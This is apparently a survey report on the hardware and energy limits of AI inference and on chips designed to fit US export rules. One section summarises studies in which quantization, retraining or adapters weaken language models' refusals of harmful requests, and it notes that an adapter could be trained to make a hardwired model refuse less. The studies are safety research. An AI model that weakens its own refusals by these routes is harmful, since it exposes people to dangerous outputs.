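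Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with AWQ and tested them on harmful requests under six settings for how randomly a model picks its next token. The original Llama answered 18 to 30 percent of the requests, depending on the setting, and the 4-bit copy answered 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points more. Gemma started at about 10 percent and rose by 6 to 7.5 points. Both models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality, fell by only about 2 percent. The 8-bit copies answered nearly as many harmful requests as the 4-bit ones, even though rounding errors are about 17 times smaller at 8 bits, so rounding alone may not explain the increase.

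Chen and colleagues found much larger increases with methods that retrain the model while quantizing it. A 4-bit Llama made with QLoRA, one of these methods, answered 42.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 0.3 percent for the original, even though the training data was harmless. But the 8-bit version answered 41.7 percent, which suggests that most of the damage came from the retraining.

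*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from llama.cpp, never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 3 points. Llama.cpp is a popular program for running models at home. Kadadekar's quality scores mainly reflect how closely a reply resembles a reference text, so they are a rough guide to ability.

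Quantization reduced a larger model's ability before it weakened refusals. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested copies of Qwen3.6-27B down to 1.13 bits per weight. Even the smallest refused about 98 percent of directly harmful requests and gave the unbiased answer to about 97 percent of ambiguous multiple-choice questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 95.2 to 87.7 percent. In open-ended answers, however, the model produced unprompted stereotypes about a quarter of the time. The evidence that quantization increases this bias is weak, although the abstract calls increased bias its main side effect. An independent judge model put the rate at 23.8 percent for the 4-bit copy and 26.6 percent at about 1 bit, and Ferrara treats the rise as provisional. There is stronger evidence that short tests miss this bias at any precision.

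In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists rate Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 1,067 sensitive questions. The linguists marked 7.4 percent as unsafe at 16 bits, 7.8 percent at 4 bits and 13.5 percent at 2 bits. The share of garbled or repetitive answers also rose at 2 bits, from 0.7 to 6.3 percent.

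The results also depend a lot on the choice of test and method. A version of Llama deliberately altered to stop refusing requests gave unsafe answers to 37 percent of the questions, yet scored exactly the same as the normal model on a multiple-choice safety test. When a language model rated the answers, the 4-bit method that was safest for Llama was the least safe for Mistral 7B.

### Why the results disagree

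*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) offers an explanation for these conflicting results. On 400 prompts designed to talk a model out of its rules, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent and a 4-bit copy with 34.8 percent. The copy also refused more of the harmless requests written in a similar style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

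Qwen2.5-3B showed the opposite change in a different test. When Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, the original model continued with harmful content 18.0 percent of the time, and the 4-bit copy did so 24.2 percent of the time. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies.

Kaya then gave the first two models artificial errors as large as the real rounding errors but in other patterns. Random errors raised compliance in some copies and lowered it in others, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing every real rounding error seemed to reverse the change in behaviour, though the reversed copies, taken alone, were not clearly different from the originals. The change also grew with the size of the real errors. So the effect depends on exactly how each weight was rounded, and two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave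 differently. Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model's behaviour, but another format with the same number of bits per weight changed Qwen's.

Tests of ability can miss these shifts. When Kaya halved the rounding errors in Llama, the model predicted text almost as well as the original, but the share of prompts it complied with had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. The explanation still needs testing on larger models, because these are small. Kaya was also the only person who labelled replies by hand.

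Quantizing the KV cache can also affect refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured the percentage of 320 harmful requests each model refused as the cache's numerical precision decreased.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
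| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 18.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5 | 36.2 | 38.4 | 35.9 | 6.6 |

Refusal rates change little at precisions down to 4 bits, then collapse at 2 bits. Individual answers can change even when the overall rate is steady. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with about a fifth of the requests it had previously refused, but its overall refusal rate fell by only two points because it began refusing other requests.

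Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. They counted refusals with a program that searches replies for typical refusal phrases, and by that count refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After they used human labels to correct for the program's mistakes, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points. An earlier version of the program had missed two-thirds of the refusals in the hand-labelled sample, some because one family of models used curly apostrophes.

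The measured effect of rounding on accuracy can also depend on how a test is scored. When Abbas and colleagues tested how well SmolLM2-1.7B spotted false answers, 4-bit rounding raised its accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored the probability it assigned to each full answer, but lowered it by 13.6 points when they had it choose a letter on the same questions.

### What restores refusals

The simplest remedy is to use more bits or a different 4-bit format, then compare the copy with the original on the same prompts. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and testing every copy, since neither the number of bits nor the loss of ability predicted which copies would change.

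Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, repairs a copy by training it to favour the original model's replies over its own. The method changes only the weights that most affect those replies. On a 4-bit Llama-2, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 42.2 percent to 1.8 percent when the method could change 60 percent of the weights, and to 13.9 percent when it could change 20 percent. The 60 percent version took 1.2 hours on a GPU and raised the MT-Bench score from 6.4 to 7.1.

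Another version of Q-resafe needs no training. It keeps the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4, which brought Llama-2 to within 1.3 points of the original in all six settings. But with the paper's default of keeping 60 percent of the weights at 16 bits, the model averages 11.2 bits per weight and loses most of the memory saving.

Other researchers build the repair into quantization. *Q-realign* (2026) keeps the activations for harmless prompts close to their original values while pushing those for harmful prompts away from them. The paper acknowledges that these aims conflict. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adjusts the model before rounding and reports better safety than other methods when both weights and activations have 4 bits.

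Ferrara tried to reduce stereotyping by letting the models reason before they answered. This roughly halved the rate in Qwen but made no difference in Gemma, so it can't replace testing each model.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Even a single copy of a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Some of this variation is deliberate, because software usually picks each token partly at random. But answers from online services vary even when the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

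In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued against the common explanation that a model's output varies between identical runs because a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The AI company multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. Kaya also got identical text when rerunning 100 prompts on the same model.

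Because chips round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds up to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result.

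Software chooses that order, and its choice can depend on how many users' requests it is processing together. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole list of numbers. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one list among several cores and combine their partial sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences in the sums are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

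Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. With ordinary software, 1,000 runs of the same prompt had produced 80 different answers, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). With the new software, every answer was the same. The rewritten operations were slower. One test took 42 seconds instead of 26, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a thread about the experiment on OpenAI's developer forum.

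The hardware's limited precision makes this variation possible, but programmers can remove the variation without changing the chip. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The fix makes answers repeatable only on the same setup. A different type of GPU or software version may still change the result, which matters for any check that reruns a job and compares outputs.

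Rounding activations can also make a model's answer to one question depend on which other questions share its batch. Abbas and colleagues regrouped the questions into different batches under LLM.int8() and counted how many answers changed. In each of six models, the count was between 57 and 119 percent of the number of answers that changed when they quantized the model. A 4-bit format that left activations at 16 bits did not have this problem.

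Small numerical changes can also decide whether a model refuses. In Kaya's tests with a supplied opening, 8-bit copies gave harmful replies at about the same overall rate as the originals, but the verdict changed for 3 to 10 percent of prompts. Testing one prompt once is therefore weak evidence that quantization has made a model safer or less safe.

### Chips for one architecture or one model

Some companies design chips around the model architecture that already dominates. Etched, a startup, designs chips specifically for transformers. Such a chip can devote more of its area to the operations that transformers use, but it may run other architectures slowly or not at all. Its owner can still install a new or corrected transformer, as long as the chip loads weights from memory.

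Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, goes further and builds the weights of one model into the chip's transistors. Its first chip, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens a second for each user, measured in its own laboratory on texts of about 1,000 tokens. The calculated ceiling for a B200 running a model of this size with 4-bit weights is about 2,000 tokens a second. To match HC1, a conventional chip would need memory bandwidth of about 68 terabytes a second, more than three times what Rubin has.

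HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres of silicon, and Taalas lists a server that draws 2.5 kilowatts. CNX Software (2026) reports that the chip is about ten times as fast as a Cerebras chip, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. The speed comes with some loss of precision because the chip stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, as beAroundHere notes in *Taalas Develops ASIC Chip Running Llama 3.1 at 17,000 Tokens Per Second*.

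Larger models need several chips. Wccftech's *this new ai chipmaker taalas hard wires ai models into silicon* reports that Taalas has run DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, on 30 chips at 12,000 tokens a second for each user. The newsletter post *Taalas HC1* describes the result as a simulation, which seems more likely. HC1 holds 8 billion weights, so R1 would fill about 84 of them, and a 30-chip version would need a much denser design.

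AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with AMD's own GPUs (AMD, 2026). But a data centre has to replace the hardwired chips to switch models, as ServeTheHome's *AMD to Acquire Taalas for Model Specific AI Inference Chips* points out. The model may also be old by the time the chip arrives. Meta released Llama 3.1, the model hardwired into HC1, in July 2024, about 19 months before Taalas presented the chip.

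Owners can still change two things on HC1: the length of text it handles, and small add-ons called low-rank adapters (LoRAs). An adapter leaves the original table of weights, W, untouched and adds a correction to its output:

y = Wx + B(Ax).

A and B are much smaller tables that the owner can train and replace. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter, meaning that A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, contains only 131,072.

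If a hardwired model turns out to give dangerous advice, its developer could filter its text with separate software or train an adapter to make it refuse. It is uncertain whether a small adapter would be enough. Q-resafe also represents its repair as a pair of smaller tables, but at rank 2,048, so for the table above the pair would contain as many numbers as W itself. Q-resafe then adds the correction to the stored weights, which is impossible when those weights are transistors.

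Freezing a model also has a safety advantage, because nobody can replace its weights with a tampered copy. But anyone who can load an adapter could still train one that makes the model refuse less. Rounding can also change refusals unpredictably, so safety tests on the 16-bit Llama do not reliably show how the 3- and 6-bit version in HC1 behaves. Taalas would need to test that version before manufacturing, because changing the weights afterwards means making a new chip.

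## How energy and heat limit where AI can run

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a model can run only where there is enough power and a way to remove the heat.

### Energy per operation and per byte

Engineers measure the energy of a single operation in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the energy each operation uses on NVIDIA's A100, mostly from published measurements.

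| Action on an A100 | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiplication or addition in a tensor core | 0.70 |
| Moving one byte from the memory inside a core | 12.7 |
| Moving one byte from the on-chip cache that all cores share | 37.7 |
| Sending one byte to another GPU | 64 |
| Moving one byte from high-bandwidth memory | 104.9 |

When the chip generates text for one user, fetching a two-byte weight from high-bandwidth memory takes about 210 picojoules, 150 times as much as the 1.4 picojoules for the arithmetic done with it. Llama 3 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights, so each token takes about 14.7 joules for memory and 0.1 joules for arithmetic. If about 150 users share each reading of the weights, memory and arithmetic use equal amounts of energy, not counting the energy for users' caches.

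Patel and Singh estimate that off-chip memory takes about 100 times as much energy to access as on-chip memory, but they use figures from a much older generation of chips. On the A100, off-chip high-bandwidth memory takes only about eight times as much energy per byte as the memory inside a core, and three times as much as the shared cache. Accessing off-chip memory does, however, take a hundred or more times as much energy as arithmetic.

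A chip also draws power while it waits. Karfakis and colleagues estimate the total as

energy = sum of (number of each action × its energy) + static power × time.

The estimates came within 3 to 7 percent of the measured energy on average. The number of actions strongly affects energy use, as A100 runs that took nearly the same time differed in energy by a factor of up to 6.6.

### From watts to tokens

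A watt is one joule per second, so power sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ available watts ÷ joules per token.

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models on H100 and B200 GPUs. In ordinary chat, Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token on a B200 handling up to 512 conversations at once. At that rate, a B200 drawing its maximum of 1,000 watts can generate about 6,600 tokens a second across all users. On reasoning problems, the same model used 0.312 joules per token, which cuts the maximum rate by about half. Energy per token rose because long answers need large caches. Only 128 answers fitted into memory together, so each reading of the weights served fewer users. Because the answers were also 11 times as long, each used 2,192 joules, compared with 95 for a chat answer.

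Serving one person at a time is much less efficient. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports 6.74 joules per token for Llama 3.2 3B on an H100 processing one request at a time. That model has a tenth as many weights as Qwen but used about 45 times as much energy per token. The number of users explains only part of the difference, because the requests also had short outputs, which spread each request's fixed energy use over few tokens.

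*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured energy per answer on devices of very different sizes. Applying the same rule to these measurements gives answers per hour.

| Device | Model | Power (watts) | Joules per answer | Answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | 9.5 | 350 | 98 |
| Workstation with Apple M4 Max | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | 240 | 840 | 1,030 |
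| Workstation with NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | 220 | 550 | 1,440 |
| B200, one query at a time | Qwen3-8B | 255 | 6,449 | 142 |
| B200, 64 queries at a time | Qwen3-8B | 883 | 548 | 5,800 |

The B200 rows come from a separate test with a larger model, so they can't be compared directly with the others, but they isolate the effect of sharing a GPU among queries. With 64 queries at a time, the GPU drew three and a half times as much power as with one, but used about a twelfth of the energy per answer.

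The phone's energy use per token looks low in this table because its model is tiny. Its memory can deliver 60 gigabytes a second, enough to read the model's 2 gigabytes of weights 30 times, so at 9.5 watts each token takes at least 0.3 joules. The busy B200 used half as much energy per token with a model eight times the size.

Shorter number formats can save energy, but they can also use more when a server is lightly loaded. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from 16 to 4 bits cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points each time the number of bits was halved. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models used 13 to 56 percent more energy than 16-bit ones when a server handled only 8 to 16 requests at once, because converting between formats adds work and a lightly loaded GPU can't use its faster 8-bit circuits. With more than 64 requests,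 the 8-bit models used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons.

### How long a phone can keep going

A phone has no fan, so the power it can use falls as it warms up. *EnerInfer* (2026) describes a stress test in which a phone continuously ran a model with 1.5 billion weights, starting from a case temperature of 37°C. At full speed, the model generated 17 tokens a second, and the phone reached its temperature limit after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. With an energy-saving setting, the model generated only 11 tokens a second, but the phone took 165 seconds to reach the limit. By then the model had generated 1,784 tokens, 2.6 times as many as at full speed.

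In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone 16 Pro generated 819 tokens in each of 20 runs, with a second's rest between runs. It was warm by the third run and stayed hot from the seventeenth. Phones respond to heat by slowing their processors, and *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that this can increase the total energy used, because the job takes longer. These tests are harsher than normal use, since a phone that gets a question every few minutes has time to cool. They are closer to an assistant working through a long task in the background.

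Running a model also drains a phone's battery quickly. A 14 watt-hour battery holds about 50,000 joules, enough for roughly 140 answers at 350 joules each if the screen and radio use no energy.

### Racks that need plumbing

Each generation of data-centre GPU has drawn more power. NVIDIA's A100 was rated at 400 watts in 2020 and the H100 at 700 watts in 2022. According to Patel and Singh, the B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, and its liquid-cooled version in the GB200 system at up to 1,200. But from the A100 to the B200, arithmetic speed per watt nearly tripled, while memory bandwidth per watt rose only about 1.6-fold. The newer chips therefore save more energy on prefill and training than on writing text for one person.

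The B200 GPU's measured energy savings over the H100 vary widely. When Chung and colleagues held both to the same response time, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35 percent. In the worst case it used 53 percent more, because two H100s met a tight time limit more efficiently than one B200.

Designers pack these chips closely together because short links are faster. A GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs, which together can draw 86 kilowatts, not counting the other equipment. For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA's planning figure is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts for 72 GPUs. This figure includes a share of the whole data centre's power.

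Air can hardly carry that much heat out of one cabinet. If the air warms by 15°C, removing 86 kilowatts takes nearly 5 cubic metres of it every second. With water that warms by the same amount, it takes about 1.4 litres a second. Liquid cooling is therefore necessary in practice at this density, and it requires pipes, pumps and equipment outside the building to release the heat.

This excludes some buyers who could afford the chips. A university or hospital with an ordinary air-cooled server room would have to rebuild it before installing such a rack, and probably order a larger electricity supply. It could instead buy less powerful cards, such as the 300-watt RTX 6000 Ada, or rent time in someone else's data centre. Renting gives access to the newest chips, but their owner still decides who may use them.

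### When the grid is the limit

Chung and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips account for 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's power. At 60 percent, a 100-megawatt site has 60 megawatts for its chips. If they all used as much energy per answer as a B200 running Qwen 3 32B, the site could produce about 630,000 chat answers a second, or 27,000 reasoning answers. Buying more chips would not raise either number once the site had used all its power.

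*Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate inference, argues that power and cooling can replace computing capacity as the main limit, and that researchers should publish joules per token alongside accuracy. It adds that better hardware alone may not relieve this limit, because people use more tokens when tokens are cheaper.

Operators can get more out of a fixed power supply, but they have to change how they run their models. Karfakis and colleagues simulated doubling the A100's memory capacity, bandwidth or arithmetic speed. With the old settings, no upgrade cut the energy per token by more than 6 percent. Choosing new batch sizes and dividing the model differently among the GPUs raised the saving to as much as 31 percent.

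Demand is growing much faster than such savings. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. OpenAI's deal with Cerebras alone covers 750 megawatts of computing through 2028, which is comparable to the output of a power station.

Malaysia has approved more data centres than its grid could supply today. Its trade minister put the combined maximum demand of 117 projects at about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Only 55 of them are operating. The energy ministry expects the whole country to need 22,500 megawatts in 2027, 11 percent of it for data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip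 curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) count 12,300 megawatts of projects with a secured electricity supply, about half of the 117 projects' maximum demand.

The government plans a separate wholesale electricity market for large users, to protect the supply of households and factories. It also intends to charge data centres for capacity they reserve but don't use, so an operator that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for all 100. This discourages companies from hoarding grid connections, but it also favours those that can fill a building with chips quickly, because a small operator would pay for power it cannot use while it waits for its chips.

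### Moving queries to local devices

If data centres are short of power, some of their work could move to laptops and desktop computers, which already have a supply. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested how much could move by running more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip, using about a million standalone questions. Half the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations and most of the rest from a collection of reasoning problems. They counted a model as "local" if it uses at most 20 billion weights per token. For chat, they counted a local model's answer as correct if a judge model rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. They compared answers to the other questions with reference answers.

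Intelligence per watt is the share of correct answers divided by the average power drawn. This measure rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 for the best local combination of model and chip. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1, and better chips contributed a factor of 1.7. The share of questions that the best single local model answered correctly rose from 23.2 to 71.3 percent.

The study's headline figure is higher, at 88.7 percent, but it assumes that someone always picks the local model that will answer correctly, which nobody can know in advance. Even the 71.3 percent figure comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which uses few of its weights for each token but must store all 120 billion, so it needs a workstation with plenty of memory. The best local model scored 88.9 percent on chat but 64.9 percent on the reasoning problems. In a smaller test of multi-step tasks with tools, the best local result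 on one benchmark was 14.2 percent, though the same model running on a server reached only 16.4 percent.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day with 80 million questions. Software sent each question either to a small model on an M4 Max or to Qwen3-235B on an H200, which processed 16 questions at a time. When the software always chose correctly, this used 80 percent less energy than sending every question to the large model. When it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, the saving was 64 percent.

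Most of this saving comes from using a smaller model, according to the study, and a data centre could use the same model. In the study's measurements, a B200 handling 64 queries at a time gets about 28 times as many correct answers per joule from Qwen3-8B as an M4 Max does. If the B200's energy use is doubled to allow for the rest of the data centre, it still gets about 14 times as many. Local devices can reduce the load on a crowded grid connection and keep working offline, but the evidence does not suggest that they use less energy than a busy data centre running the same model.

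The comparison per watt is less reliable. According to the study, the B200 delivers 1.4 times the M4 Max's intelligence per watt when each handles one query. The study's scores imply that the M4 Max drew about 350 watts running Qwen3-32B and the B200 about 250. But the lowest power rating the study gives for its eight chips is 145 watts, which seems to be the M4 Max's. At 145 watts, the M4 Max would have delivered more intelligence per watt than the B200.

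Accuracy per watt also doesn't account for how long a task takes. In the multi-step test, the M4 Max had over four times the accuracy per watt of a server with eight H100s running the same model, because it drew a fifth of the power. But it took 11 times as long, so each task used more than twice as much energy. Accuracy per watt is useful for a device that might overheat, but energy per answer is a better measure for an electricity bill.

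### Drones and vehicles

Military engineers work to limits on size, weight and power, which are tightest on small drones. A drone's AI module shares the battery with the motors, and every gram of computer or cooling equipment makes the motors draw more power. Suppose a quadcopter needs 150 watts to hover and has a 75-watt-hour battery, enough for 30 minutes. Even if the added hardware weighed nothing, a 15-watt module would cut the flight to 27 minutes, a 240-watt workstation chip to less than 12, and a B200 at full power to less than four.

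Drone makers therefore use small commercial modules designed for robots and cameras. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone carries a Chinese-made minicomputer with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module. Modules in that family draw roughly 7 to 60 watts.

An iPhone's memory is easily fast enough for a model that recognises objects in video. A vision model with 10 million weights takes up 20 megabytes at 16 bits. Running it on 30 camera images a second means reading 0.6 gigabytes a second, about 1 percent of what the phone's memory can deliver. A drone with similar memory could run the model on board and keep following a vehicle after an opponent jams its radio link to a pilot or a distant data centre.

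Language models are much less suitable. On the iPhone, Qwen3-4B took 37 seconds to answer a question and drew 9.5 watts. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover about 550 metres in that time. A small power budget therefore makes it hard to run a model that could interpret a complicated written order or explain why a target might be protected.

A ground vehicle has more power to spare. Its engine can generate several kilowatts, enough for a few workstation GPUs, so it could run models with tens of billions of weights. But the vehicle still needs a way to remove heat from a sealed and possibly armoured compartment, and a full rack of current AI chips needs more power than most vehicles can generate.

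### What electricity use reveals

The operator of a large data centre cannot easily hide its electricity use from the power company. The power supply limits how much computing the site can do, but very different sets of chips can use the same amount of power. Suppose a site draws 50 megawatts and 60 percent of it reaches the chips. The site could be running 75,000 A100s or 30,000 B200s at full power, and the B200s could do nearly three times as much arithmetic. The range of possibilities is even wider if the chips are lightly used, because they then draw less power. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' batching test, the B200 drew 255 watts with one query and 883 watts with 64.

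Electricity use is better at exposing a false claim. If a company has imported 10,000 B200s and says they are busy, the chips should together draw at least 2.5 megawatts, even if each is handling only one query. A site that uses only 1 megawatt can't be running them as claimed. The chips may be switched off, still in their boxes or in another country, and an inspector would have to visit to find out.

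On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Malaysia wants this information because some companies have rented space in its data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. A US rule requiring licences for advanced chips shipped to Malaysia took effect a week after his announcement. The technology site Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, argues that power data could expose discrepancies but that deriving the number of chips from it is "virtually impossible". The minister did not say whether operators would have to provide model names and serial numbers or admit inspectors.

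He later narrowed the plan so that data centres will have to declare only GPUs that fall under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). This weakens the comparison with electricity use, because the meter also measures power used by chips that operators don't have to declare. A site could re-export its controlled GPUs, replace them with ones it doesn't have to declare and still use a plausible amount of power. The government could still close this gap in its data-centre bill, which it expects to bring to Parliament in 2027.

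Total electricity use also doesn't show who the computing is for. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, Malaysia has not required data centres to identify their end users, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. A government ministry has begun collecting customer information, but a company that only rents out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips in its building.

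## Chips designed to fit export limits

Malaysia's declarations will cover only GPUs whose specifications put them under US export controls. Since 2022, NVIDIA has designed several chips for China that stay just under the American limits. The US government has responded by changing what it measures or by requiring a licence even for chips under the limits.

### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary, explains the formula:

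TPP = 2 × peak multiply-and-add operations per second (in trillions) × bit length.

The 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Data sheets usually include it already. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

With 16-bit numbers, the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. NVIDIA also advertises twice this speed for tables in which two of every four weights are zero, but TPP excludes that figure.

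The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. BIS added this measure in 2023 because a buyer could get around a limit on TPP by using many small chips. If a designer splits one large chip into ten equal chips, each has a tenth of the TPP but the same performance density.

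### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The first limits, in October 2022, applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on a scale much like TPP and also had links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Because the limits applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, NVIDIA could avoid them by reducing one of the two figures. It sold China the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, an H100 with the same cut.

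The table gives the main figures from NVIDIA's data sheets, with the later chips for comparison. Link speeds count both directions together.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
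| H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 192 | 8.0 | 1,800 |

Slower links between chips matter when many chips work as one machine, especially in training, but they make no difference to a model that fits on one chip.

### How DeepSeek adapted to the H800

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. Each server held eight, joined by the slowed links, and each GPU had its own network card for reaching other servers. DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that a GPU could send about 160 gigabytes a second to other GPUs in the same server and about 40 gigabytes a second to a GPU in another server.

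During training, DeepSeek's clearest response to the slow links was to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits each table of weights among several GPUs. It instead gave each group of GPUs a few whole layers and passed the results from one group to the next, which needs far less communication. A scheduling method called DualPipe sends batches through this sequence of groups from both ends and overlaps the arithmetic for one batch with the data transfers for another, so the GPUs are idle for less time.

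DeepSeek also restricted which experts a token can use. It split each layer's 256 experts into eight groups of 32 and put each group on its own server. If a token's eight experts were on eight servers, the GPU would have to send eight copies of the token's data over the slow network. DeepSeek therefore limited the router to choosing experts on at most four servers. The GPU sends one copy to each server, and the faster links inside the server pass it on to the right experts. This at least halves the network traffic in the worst case, but the router sometimes has to skip an expert with a higher score. The restriction affects how the model learns, so the weights reflect a feature of DeepSeek's 2024 machines even when people run them on quite different hardware.

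DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data sent between GPUs and the delay from sending it. The GPUs send tokens to the experts as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers. During training, up to 20 of each H800's 132 cores managed communication instead of doing arithmetic for the model. TPP counts those cores at full speed, so the H800's rating overstates the computing performance DeepSeek got from it.

The export rule explains only part of this. H100 servers have the same kind of network cards, and the gap between their internal links and the network is even wider, so choosing experts on few servers would help there too. DeepSeek's compressed KV cache saves memory on any chip. The network between servers is also the bottleneck in the paper's estimate of decode speed. If every GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, exchanging data over that network limits V3 to about 67 tokens a second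 per user. With the links of a GB200 rack, the limit would be about 1,200.

DeepSeek trained a model on H800s despite their slower links. It reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. Nobody has published a matching run on H100s, so it is unknown how much longer the training took on H800s.

### Slower arithmetic: the H20

BIS dropped the link-speed test a year later, in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The strictest controls now covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A second tier covered weaker chips, with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The A800 and H800 had kept their full arithmetic speed, so both now needed a licence.

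NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the second tier's threshold. It appears to be the H100's silicon with many cores disabled, which would put its density at 2.9, also just under the limit. NVIDIA gave it faster and larger memory than the H100's and restored the links to full speed, because the new rule limited neither.

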